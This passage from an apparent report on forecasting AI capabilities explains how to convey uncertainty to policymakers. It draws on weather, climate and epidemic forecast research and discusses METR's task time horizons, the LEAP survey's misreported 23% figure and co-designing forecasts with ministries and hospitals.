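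The 12 successes also come from one network. A model with a 78% chance of getting through Zero Energy would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so the true success rate on that network is probably above 78%. More runs on it, however many, would not show how well the model does on other networks.

A minister will not read a page of caveats, but two clauses are often enough, one for the main reason the truth could be worse and one for the main reason it could be better. For Zero Energy, the caveat could be "With more time the model might do even better, but an alert security team might stop it." The right caveat depends on the reader. The second clause should give little reassurance to a hospital where nobody monitors the network at night, because its network is then as undefended as the one in the test.

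### What readers of test reports ask for

A reader can add the right caveat only if the testers publish their conditions. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) studied how often testers do this and built a tool to help. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, then interviewed 12 people (ten according to the abstract) from nine organisations between February and April 2026. The interviewees included technical evaluators, AI engineers and people who work on policy.

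Interviewees described which details they needed, which were merely helpful, and where existing documents caused trouble. Their answers varied with their role. Ten of them discussed the problem of reducing an evaluation to a model, a test name and a score, which hides how broad or specific a claim the results can support. For example, a model might score 80% on a safety test overall but do badly on the one category that a regulator cares about.

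The resulting cards let a reader trace a headline score back to the subtest and scoring rule behind it. They also flag missing settings and documentation gaps, and show whether the developer or an outsider reported the result and whether two scores are comparable. Researchers and policy readers get different views of the same record.

When Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 published results, 96.5% of combinations of model, test and scoring method lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the work. For 98.2% of pairings of model and test, only one party had reported results. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. If an official compares two companies' scores, the difference may therefore come from the test settings rather than from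 the models.

The cards deal with the first link in the chain. A regulator could use them to see that a tester had switched off a model's safeguards, but a hospital could not use them to check whether its backups work. Twelve interviews can show what kind of information people want, but to test whether the cards improve decisions, researchers would need to observe people making decisions.

### Whether each added link adds guesswork

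A sceptic could reasonably prefer the bare test result. AISI knows that the model succeeded 12 times out of 12, but nobody knows how likely a criminal group is to attack a hospital with a similar model. Multiplying one guess by another can produce an official-looking number that means very little.

The health ministry's decision shows how large the uncertainty can be. Suppose forecasters give a 90% chance that models able to break into hospital networks will exist by 2028 and, if they do, an 80% chance that attackers can get one. If attackers get one, the forecasters see a 70% chance of a serious attempt on the hospitals, and a 60% chance that the defences then fail. Multiplying the four gives 30%, the ministry's December forecast. But if the chance of an attempt could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and the chance that defences fail anywhere from 30% to 80%, the result could range from 9% to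 52%, which includes the ministry's threshold of 20%.

A minister who hears only "12 out of 12" has to guess the links herself, and may assume that attacks on hospitals are certain to succeed or that the simulation is irrelevant to hospitals. Writing the links down also shows which evidence would help most. If an audit found that hospital defences would fail 80% of the time, the probability of a successful attack would be at least 23%, and the ministry should harden its networks. If the audit found 30%, the probability would be at most 19%, and it should not. Either result would let the ministry decide without learning more about the attackers, and the ministry could order the audit itself.

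The objection is stronger where nobody has evidence for a link. In that case, it is better to write "unknown" than to invent a percentage, and to show what the decision would be if the value were high and if it were low. The chain can also leave out other routes to the same harm, such as the attacks using cheap models that the NCSC reported in November. Forecasters should include all the routes in any total they give a minister.

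The total risk also depends on how many organizations a decision-maker is responsible for. In a country with 200 hospital groups, each with a 1% chance of a successful attack this year, the security chief of one group may reasonably spend her budget on something else. If the attacks are independent, the health minister faces an 87% chance that at least one group will be hit. Attacks that share a tool or a supplier would tend to happen together, which makes both a year with no attacks and a year with many more likely.

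Weather services can compare forecast impacts with the damage that followed, and the WMO recommends building the tools and networks to do so. For AI, the equivalent would be a record of attacks that shows which models the attackers used, which defences failed and which services stopped. Without that record, officials can't learn which of these steps they keep misjudging.

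## State the uncertainty so that it is understood

The health ministry's forecasters put the chance of a successful attack on its hospitals at 30%, but the evidence for two links was poor, so the chance could be anywhere from 9% to 52%. An adviser now has to put this in a briefing. The adviser could write "An attack is a real possibility", but that leaves out the number, and "30%" alone leaves out the uncertainty. "Between 9% and 52%" may leave the minister wondering what to do. Researchers have tested some of these wordings, mostly with weather and climate forecasts.

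### Words or numbers

In 1951 US intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

An official scale for probability words doesn't always prevent readers from misinterpreting them. The UN's climate panel (IPCC) uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" for one of at most 10%. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had 223 volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probability that each one conveyed. Many answers fell outside the official ranges, even when readers could consult the scale.

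*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the exercise with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Readers again took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their estimates improved, and they distinguished better between phrases, when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase in the sentence itself. The pattern was similar in all 17 languages tested.

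This pull towards the middle can change a decision. Suppose a forecaster who means 5% writes "very unlikely", and the health minister takes it to mean 25%. She has decided to harden the hospital networks if the probability is above 20%, so she spends £20 million that the forecast did not justify.

Scales also differ between institutions. "Likely" means at least 66% to the IPCC, but 55% to 75% on the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use. The NCSC warned that a breach of some company networks was "possible – perhaps likely". The British yardstick defines "likely" but not plain "possible", which could mean 5% or 50%. A company with a threshold of 20% cannot tell whether the agency's estimate is above or below it.

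Giving people a probability can improve their decisions as well as their comprehension. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), students played the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they chose between treating the roads against ice for $1,000 and risking a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. By the cost-loss rule, they should have treated the roads whenever the chance of freezing was above about 17%. Some students saw only the forecast temperature, while others also saw the probability of freezing. Those who saw the probability made better decisions, trusted the forecast more, and lost less trust when it was wrong.

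Unlike a minister, those students knew both costs exactly and could learn from one night to the next. But the experiment contradicts the common belief that ordinary people cannot use a probability. Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2022) reviewed the research in *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* and similarly concluded that members of the public can understand and use probabilities if forecasters present them carefully, though results vary with the format and the situation.

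Some readers will want words, and the minister's private office may not pass on a bare percentage. The sensible compromise is to put both in the same sentence: "A major attack in 2028 is unlikely (about a 30% chance), but the chance is well above the level at which hardening pays for itself."

A probability also needs a clearly stated event. For *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked people in five cities what that forecast meant. New York was the only city where most people chose the standard meaning, that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. Elsewhere, many thought it would rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area. "A 30% chance of an AI attack on hospitals" is similarly unclear, because it could refer to one hospital or the whole country, and to one year or the next ten.

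### A single figure or a range

In February 1997, the US National Weather Service forecast that the Red River would crest at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota. The city raised its defences to two or three feet above that level. In April the river reached 54 feet and flooded most of the city, and nearly all of its about 50,000 residents had to leave.

An error of five feet was ordinary for such forecasts. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), past errors implied a margin of about nine feet either way, which meant about a 35% chance that the river would overtop a 51-foot levee. The forecasters did not publish that margin. *Who Decides? Forecasts and Responsibilities in the 1997 Red River Flood* (Pielke, 1999) found that some people had taken 49 feet as the most the river could reach. A city that believes this has no reason to pay for a 55-foot defence.

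The margin alone might not have helped much. "Between 40 and 58 feet" fairly summarizes what the forecasters knew, but an engineer would still have to work out what it meant for the levee. It would have been more useful to say, "The crest will probably be about 49 feet, but there is about one chance in three that it will overtop the levee." Forecasters who know which threshold matters for the user's decision should give the chance of crossing it. Otherwise, they should give a range and say how often the outcome should fall inside it, because a reader who mistakes a 60% range for a 95% one will expect the outcome to fall outside it 5% of the time instead of 40%.

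Silver reports that the forecasters held back the margin partly because they feared the public would lose confidence in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. The experiments used figures such as unemployment and migration, and one ran on the BBC News website. Some people saw only the figure, others saw it with a numerical range, and in some of the experiments others read a general statement that it was uncertain. The range slightly reduced trust in the figure and hardly affected trust in its source, while the general statement reduced trust more.

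These were estimates of present facts, and the readers were members of the public, so the result may not apply to a minister reading a forecast. It is still a reason to avoid the most common caveat in official writing, "there is considerable uncertainty". The phrase seems to reduce trust more than a range does, and it would not have helped Grand Forks decide how high to build.

### Why three categories fail users

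Seasonal rainfall forecasts usually sort past years into a dry third, a middle third and a wet third, and give a probability for each. The October 1997 forecast for southern California, for example, gave a 50% chance of above-normal rain. A forecast with no information would give each third a 33% chance.

The format is simple, but its boundaries come from the rainfall record and seldom match the thresholds that matter for anyone's decision. In an invented district, the driest third of years, classed as "below normal", get less than 500 millimetres of rain. Maize fails below 400 millimetres, which happens one year in ten. A farmer should switch to drought-tolerant seed if the chance of failure is above 15%. This year's forecast raises the chance of a "below normal" season from 33% to 45%. If the chance of failure rises in proportion, it reaches 13.5% and she should plant as usual. If the forecasters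 expect a severe drought, it might be 25% and she should switch. The published forecast is 45% in both cases, so she cannot tell which one she faces.

Readers also tend to treat the most likely category as the prediction. If a forecast gives a 45% chance of a dry season, they take it to mean that the season will be dry, even though it gives a 55% chance that the season will be normal or wet.

Hansen, Dinku and colleagues (2022) propose a remedy in *Flexible Forecast Presentation Overcomes Longstanding Obstacles to Using Probabilistic Seasonal Forecasts*. Forecasters show the whole range of possible rainfall totals, with their probabilities, beside the local historical record and let each user choose a threshold. The farmer can ask about 400 millimetres and a reservoir manager about 700 using the same forecast, so the forecasters don't have to guess in advance which threshold matters.

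AI forecasters could do the same with dates. Suppose a panel's median date for some dangerous capability is the end of 2029. That one date hides most of what the panel believes:

| Capability arrives by the end of | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% |
| 2028 | 35% |
| 2029 | 50% |
| 2030 | 60% |

A hospital that needs until the end of 2028 to replace its records system can see a 35% chance that the capability will arrive before it finishes. A minister asked to fund a permanent defence can see a 40% chance that the capability will still not exist at the start of 2031. They could not have worked out these probabilities from the date "2029" alone.

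But offering every format at once would make the answer hard to find. A briefing can begin with the one probability that bears on the reader's decision and put the full table in an annex for the adviser who has to answer follow-up questions.

### Which doubts to keep apart

A single range can mix several kinds of doubt, and a decision-maker can do something different about each.

| Source of doubt | What the reader does not know | What would reduce it |
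|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How capable today's models are | More test tasks and more attempts |
| Trend | Whether progress will continue at its recent rate | Results from later models |
| Expert disagreement | Which forecasters are right | Finding out which assumptions they disagree about |
| Untested conditions | Whether the result holds outside the test | Tests on messier work or against active defenders |

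Panels usually report a median or an average, which can easily hide disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from individual experts' own uncertainty.

Suppose two panels both give the health ministry an average of 30%. Everyone on the first panel says 30%, while half of the second say 5% and half say 55%. If the minister has to decide today and has no reason to favour either camp, 30% is a reasonable estimate in both cases and she should harden the networks. But with the second panel, she would gain a lot by finding out why the camps disagree. If they disagree about how well hospitals patch their systems, an audit could settle it before she spends the money.

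Errors in measurement and in trend also affect a forecast date differently. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, and today's estimate is twice the true length, the forecast date for any given length is only four months too early. An error in the doubling time shifts the date more for longer tasks. Going from five-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month requires about five doublings, or roughly 20 months if each takes four months and 35 if each takes seven.

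### METR's time horizon

Those task lengths come from the research non-profit METR, whose chart of AI progress is among the most widely quoted evidence in AI policy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the chart does not show how long an AI model can work alone, although many people think it does.

METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer for people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty in hours of human labour, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

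The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

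Whether 50% is the right success rate depends on how the model will be used. A criminal who can easily make 20 attempts may be content with a model that usually fails. A hospital that wants AI to patch its servers unsupervised needs it to be right nearly every time, and METR notes that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating. Requiring a higher success rate can greatly shorten the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026, but its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes. METR cannot estimate a 99% horizon because that would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths.

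The horizon also varies with the type of work. METR found that horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Even its software tasks are self-contained and need no knowledge of a particular company's code, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

In January 2026 one of the measure's creators tried to correct some of these misreadings in a note for METR. His example was Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon METR had estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The top of the interval is about 11 times the bottom, so anyone who quotes "nearly five hours" without the interval makes the same mistake as the forecasters at Grand Forks.

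Even that interval leaves out some uncertainty, because it mainly reflects the chance that a different set of tasks would have given a different answer, and it assumes that the statistical method is sound. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the method that had made its curves slightly too shallow. METR reported that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lower Opus 4.5's horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 3 hours 51 minutes, which is well within the original interval.

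Other reasonable choices matter more. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, largely because it did unusually well on a few tasks. The human times are rough too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid timings from people for 29% of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. METR's analysis suggests that one in five such estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four.

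The trend in METR's time horizons is much more certain than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time might still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the check could not rule out.

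Doubling the horizon does not mean that AI is twice as capable. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

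METR can measure a model well only if it has enough tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of such tasks. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that none of METR's tasks took longer than 30 hours and that the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

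It raised the ceiling in November by adding much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Even with the added tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in their report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that measurement is becoming more difficult.

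Part of the difficulty is that a computer cannot check much of the work that matters. METR's update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The gap may also be large in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR-style horizons with OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-style figure was 33 times longer. The two measure different kinds of task, so both may be right, but a reader who applied METR's figure to office work could be badly misled.

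### The 23% that was not a probability

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One of the most quotable results was that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario for AI progress. Most readers would assume the institute had asked each expert how likely rapid progress was.

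The survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress, then asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched what had happened. The 23% was therefore a predicted share of the panel's votes, not a probability. In the same way, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think she is 90% likely to win, so it would be wrong to report the 55% as her chance of winning.

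Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem but could not convince the institute. The blogger titotal then took up the argument in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and convinced it. The report's main text implied that experts had given the probability of rapid progress, and a footnote implied that they had given the probability that the panel would choose "rapid", but the survey had asked for the share of panellists who would choose it.

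The vote share an expert predicts can differ greatly from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose she believes that 85% of panellists would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and that 20% would choose it if progress were slower. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, she should predict a vote share of about 35%. She should predict a vote share of 23% only if she gives rapid progress about a 5% chance.

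By early December the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert predicts that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress most closely matches the rapid scenario. It made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The new wording matches the question, but it doesn't fix the answers. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one respondent, an experienced forecaster, admitted that he had misread it. Some experts may have given their own probability of rapid progress and others a vote share, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

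The Forecasting Research Institute had a good reason for its unusual question. It wants to score its panellists' accuracy, and people in 2030 may well disagree about whether progress was rapid, whereas a vote produces a definite result. It also pointed out that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, so one flawed question did little harm to the whole. titotal accepts both points but notes that people often quote single figures from long reports, and that this figure was an obvious candidate. He suggests asking experts directly what they believe, then adding a separate question that can be scored. In a later wave of the survey, the institute asked for timelines for the rapid scenario.

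The three scenarios also had the weakness of three-category rainfall forecasts. Bouchard thought even the slow scenario was ambitious, because it included robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. An expert who expected less than that still had to forecast the votes for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and readers could not have worked out that expert's view from the result.

Caveats can disappear even when the question is clear. In February 2026 the institute reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a benchmark of forecasting skill by 2028. Its full report explained that some respondents thought the test's design favoured AI, for instance because it had many questions about weather, sport and finance. The blog post said only that the achievement's significance "is debated". Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* complained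 about this. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the caveat, but its quotations from the two documents support the complaint. A qualification that matters to the decision should be in the same sentence as the number, where a summary is less likely to drop it.

### A briefing before and after

Imagine that in late January 2026 an adviser is briefing the head of a regulator, who has to decide whether to bring forward a review of AI companies' safeguards from 2027 to the autumn of 2026. This is the adviser's first draft:

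> AI can now work on its own for nearly five hours, and that time is doubling every few months. It is likely to manage a full day by the end of the year. Experts put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 23%. There is considerable uncertainty about all these figures.

At the time, Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon that METR had measured. Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, had just published her forecast for the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The adviser can use both in a second draft:

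> The best AI model tested so far completes about half of software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The true figure could be anywhere from two to 20 hours, because the test includes few long tasks. One experienced forecaster expects the figure to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The test includes only self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, so we do not know how well AI would do work that depends on colleagues or judgement. If a 20% chance of passing 40 hours this year is too high to leave the review until 2027, the review should move to the autumn.

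| First draft | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "work on its own for nearly five hours" | Confuses the difficulty of a task with how long the model runs, and leaves out the failures | Describes the tasks and gives the success rate |
| "nearly five hours", with no range | Hides an interval whose top is 11 times its bottom | Gives the range and the reason for it |
| "likely to manage a full day" | "Likely" could mean 55% or 90%, and a day could be eight hours or 24 | Gives a median and a range, with the probability of each part |
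| "Experts put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 23%" | Reports a predicted vote share as a probability, and 2030 is too late to affect this decision | Deletes it |
| "considerable uncertainty about all these figures" | Costs trust and does not help the reader choose | Separates doubt about today's measurement, next year's progress and untested work |

The second draft is about twice as long, and a busy official may read only part of it. If the adviser has to cut it to two sentences, they should keep the forecast with its range and the final sentence about the review. The measurement of Opus 4.5 can go in an annex, because the regulator's choice depends on what AI will be able to do in the autumn.

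The draft also relies on one person's forecast, an acknowledged limitation. Adding a second forecast from someone with a different view would show the regulator how much the forecast depends on whom the adviser happened to ask.

By March, Cotra thought her forecasts for software were "much too conservative", because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. By November, the best models were completing tasks that take about a working week, close to the 40-hour mark that she had given them a 20% chance of exceeding. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough. A regulator with the first draft could only have concluded that progress was faster than what the draft called "likely", whereas a regulator with the second could see that the outcome was near the top of the range and that she should ask whether the next forecast had moved up.

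## Design the forecast with the people who will use it

The adviser who rewrote that briefing had to guess that a 20% chance of passing 40 hours would matter to the regulator. If the two had talked months earlier, the adviser might have learned that the regulator cared more about hacking than about software tasks in general, or that she could not move the review without a minister's consent. In co-design, which climate researchers often call co-production, producers and users shape a forecast together, starting with the choice of question.

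### The sequence

Nyamakura, Masih and colleagues (2025), in *Typologies of climate service co-creation approaches in practice*, compared frameworks for co-designing climate services and identified six stages, from bringing people together to delivering the finished service. A similar sequence for a capability forecast would be:

1. Map the user's calendar and decisions, including who signs off each one and when it closes.
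2. Draft the forecast questions together.
3. Test a mock forecast. Show users an invented result in the intended format and ask what they would do.
4. Run a past case. Give users what was known on some earlier date and ask what they would have decided.
5. Deliver the real forecast, with a forecaster present to answer questions.
6. Revise the questions and the format after users have made a decision with them.

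Teams often neglect the last two steps. In a study of 33 climate projects in Europe and Africa, Nyamakura and colleagues found no evidence of joint evaluation in nine projects and no evidence of joint delivery in 14.

A mock forecast is worth testing even on experienced users. In *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts*, Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues asked 231 US county emergency managers about imaginary seasonal flood forecasts. Some read that "1 out of every 10" homes in a community of 1,000 could suffer severe damage, and others read that there was a "0.1 probability" of such damage. When asked how likely they were to activate a costly emergency plan, 68% of the first group chose one of the top three points on a seven-point scale, compared with 39% of the second.

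Wernstedt and colleagues treat the two wordings as equivalent and attribute the gap to difficulty with numbers. But "1 out of every 10 homes" suggests 100 damaged homes, while "0.1 probability" could mean a small chance of any damage, so some managers may have pictured a different flood. A mock forecast would expose either problem before it affected a real decision.

The managers' choices also depended on whether the question emphasised gains or losses. When a plan was described as certain to save 25 of 100 homes, 65% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result, but only 9% did when it was described as certain to leave 75 homes destroyed. These are survey answers, and 83% of the invited managers did not respond, so the results may not match what managers do before a real flood.

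Users' stated preferences are not always a good guide, so Germany's weather service built a website that gave emergency managers five displays of the same probabilities and recorded which ones they opened. *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) describes this and a separate project with road workers, in which forecasters and users agreed on a trial case at a workshop and applied probabilities to one type of decision. It also cites a survey in which about 30% of emergency managers would start preparing for a storm at a probability of 50% and about 35% would wait for 70%, so one warning level could not have suited both groups.

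### Workshops for farmers in Zimbabwe

Between 2000 and 2004, researchers tested whether subsistence farmers in Zimbabwe could use seasonal forecasts and would benefit from them. They first checked whether farmers could work with probabilities, according to a chapter published by Tudor Rose. Almost 100 farmers bet on a roulette wheel that was half red and half green, with a higher payout for green. At first nearly everyone placed some bets on red. By the end of the session, almost half put all their bets on green.

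In another game, the wheel had two areas, "good rains" and "drought". Planting maize paid five Zimbabwe dollars in good rains and nothing in a drought, while millet paid three and two. If p is the probability of good rains, maize pays 5p on average and millet pays 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so maize is the better bet when p is above 50%. When the researchers changed the sizes of the areas, the farmers changed their bets, and so practised using a decision threshold without anyone having to explain the formula.

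The researchers then held yearly workshops in four communities and invited about 50 farmers to each. Farmers began by discussing the previous season's forecast, the rain that fell and the seed that did best. They described the local signs they used to predict the coming season. The researchers presented the new official forecast, only days old, and used local records to translate it into amounts of rain. Agricultural advisers discussed which seed to buy and when to plant.

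*Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers* (Patt, Suarez and Gwata, 2005) reports the results, based on a two-year survey of 495 households. Most farmers who had attended a workshop said they had changed a decision because of the forecast, compared with only about 10% of those who had heard it elsewhere. Over both years, farmers who used the forecast had harvests 9.4% better than other farmers', a statistically significant difference. The advantage was 18.7% in 2004, when rainfall was near normal, and 3.6% in 2003, a dry year, though the 2003 difference could easily have been chance.

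Self-selection weakens both results. In two of the four communities, the people who attended the workshops were already very good farmers, so the researchers had to exclude those communities when comparing attendees with non-attendees. The harvest figures compare people who chose to use the forecast with people who did not. As Tudor Rose explains, the researchers measured each harvest against the same farmer's past harvests, which should remove the effect of some farmers being consistently better than others. But a farmer who had spare cash for new seed in 2004 could have been more able to use the forecast and more likely to have a good harvest.

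A later study in Senegal dealt with self-selection more thoroughly. In the Kaffrine region, a group of forecasters, agricultural researchers and advisers had produced forecasts for farmers since 2015, while the Kaolack region had no such group. After correcting statistically for self-selection, *Transforming climate science into usable services* (Chiputwa, Wainaina and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the group increased awareness of forecasts by 18%, access by 12% and use by 10%. The increase in use is much smaller than the fivefold difference in Zimbabwe, but it comes from a large national programme and a stronger comparison.

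### Organisations between scientists and users

A boundary organisation serves both scientists and the people who use their work. Its staff know enough science to judge what a forecast can support, and spend enough time with users to know what they have to decide. One example is GLISA, the Great Lakes Integrated Sciences and Assessments programme in North America. *Overcoming barriers during the co-production of climate information for decision-making* (Briley, Brown and Kalafatis, 2015), written by three of its climate and social scientists, describes three problems that recurred at the start of its projects.

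The first was vocabulary. Clients often asked for "downscaled climate projections", which to a scientist means fine-resolution output from a climate model, but most wanted a plain description of how the climate would affect their area. Similarly, an official who asks for "AGI timelines" may want to know whether a hospital's new records system will be ready in time.

Clients had also seen impressive maps of other regions and assumed that more detailed data would be more valuable. But many of the available data sets left out important effects of the Great Lakes on the local climate.

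Finally, clients often asked for climate data before they had defined their problem, hoping that the data would reveal their weak points. GLISA's staff found it quicker to ask what problems clients already had and then look for data on those. For example, the managers of Isle Royale, an island national park in Lake Superior, had model figures for temperature and rainfall, but they were worried about the island's falling wolf numbers. New wolves can arrive only by crossing the ice in winter, and the model did not simulate lake ice. GLISA combined observations with the general warming trend and concluded that ice bridges would become rarer. If no breeding females were left, the park would have to intervene to keep a wolf population.

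Sometimes the discussion shows that users do not need a better forecast. On the Huron River in Michigan, some dam operators and stormwater managers had argued for postponing adaptation until better climate data arrived. After reviewing the projections with GLISA and a local river council, they agreed that the major dams could probably withstand extreme flows. The real weakness was that the river's 17 significant dams were under 11 authorities, most of which did not talk to each other during floods. The council set up regular meetings between the operators.

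These reflections come from people connected with GLISA, so they are better evidence of the problems than of GLISA's success in solving them. In AI, AISI is partly a boundary organisation because it advises the government, but it also produces test results and may not be the best judge of whether a minister needs them. A regional health network, or another organisation that hospitals already trust, could do for hospitals what the river council did for dam operators.

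### What policymakers wanted from epidemic forecasts

Ministers work through advisers and committees, so farmers and dam operators are an imperfect guide to their needs. Evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic is more relevant. For *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 143 people from 46 countries, most of whom had been involved in COVID-19 policy discussions, and interviewed 13.

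Respondents received policy briefs and graphs less often than they wanted them, and scientific papers more often. Interviewees said senior meetings rarely used interactive dashboards. One policymaker described the choices as binary, such as whether to order more tests. Another recalled decision-makers asking whether things would be "twice as bad, half as bad, or about the same".

Contact with the forecasters was one of the most common reasons respondents gave for trusting a forecast. In high-income countries 68% of respondents cited it, compared with 46% in low-income countries, where only 13 people answered the question. Some interviewees said officials resisted foreign models because outsiders had imposed them without consultation.

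Officials' questions also changed during the pandemic. They first asked how large the epidemic would be, then when hospitals would be busiest, and later what would happen if they lifted restrictions. In Australia, their focus moved from intensive-care occupancy to measures such as staff absence. A forecaster who never revised the questions agreed at the start would have been answering the wrong ones within months.

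Christen and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks, and participants were recalling events from several years earlier. The study measured what gave people confidence in forecasts, which could include bad ones. Regular contact between modelers and decision-makers may also be rare outside a crisis. *Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling* (Doms, Kramer and Shaman, 2018) surveyed 39 US public health practitioners in 2015 and found that 46% used models in their work but only 21% communicated directly with the people who built them.

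### A health ministry's first meeting

Suppose the health ministry that is considering whether to harden its hospital networks had started co-design in September 2026, six months before its deadline. Someone from a boundary organisation could chair the first meeting, with these people in the room:

| Person | What they contribute | What they do not decide |
|---|---|---|
| The official who will advise the minister | The options, the deadline and the minister's likely threshold | The forecast |
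| A finance official | When the money is available and what else it could buy | The forecast |
| Managers from a large and a small hospital | Which systems are weak and how long wards can work on paper | How much the ministry spends |
| A government tester and a security analyst | What models did in tests and what attackers are doing | Which harms matter most |
| Forecasters | Questions that they can answer now and score later | The threshold |
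| An AI company's engineer, for one session only | How the company's model and safeguards work | The questions, the threshold or the forecast |

The meeting should produce a single page that everyone accepts as accurate. It might read:

> The minister will decide by 31 March 2027 whether to spend £20 million on hardening hospital networks. She would probably do so if the chance of a major attack in 2028 were above 20%. A major attack is one that forces at least five hospitals to cancel planned operations for two days. Forecasters will give an estimate in December and update it in early March. Nobody at the meeting knew how long small hospitals can work without electronic records, so the ministry will ask three of them by the end of October.

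Some of the evidence will be secret, such as unpublished test results, intelligence about criminals and lists of weak hospital systems. The group can agree on the question without seeing any of it. A few forecasters with security clearance can then read it and give the probability and whatever reasons they can share. They should also state roughly how much the secret evidence changed their estimate, so that the minister knows how far she is relying on material that her own advisers cannot check. They can hold a confidential result that is not urgent until the next scheduled update, because a sudden revision would reveal that something had happened.

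A company that supplies confidential results may correct factual errors and ask the forecasters to remove details that would help an attacker. It should do so in writing, and the ministry should keep a list of the changes.

At the second meeting, the official could look at mock forecasts of 10%, 30% and 60% and say what the minister would do in response to each. If the minister would do the same thing in every case, the group should drop the forecasting question. A member of the minister's private office should also see the mock forecasts and say whether the office would pass them on to the minister.

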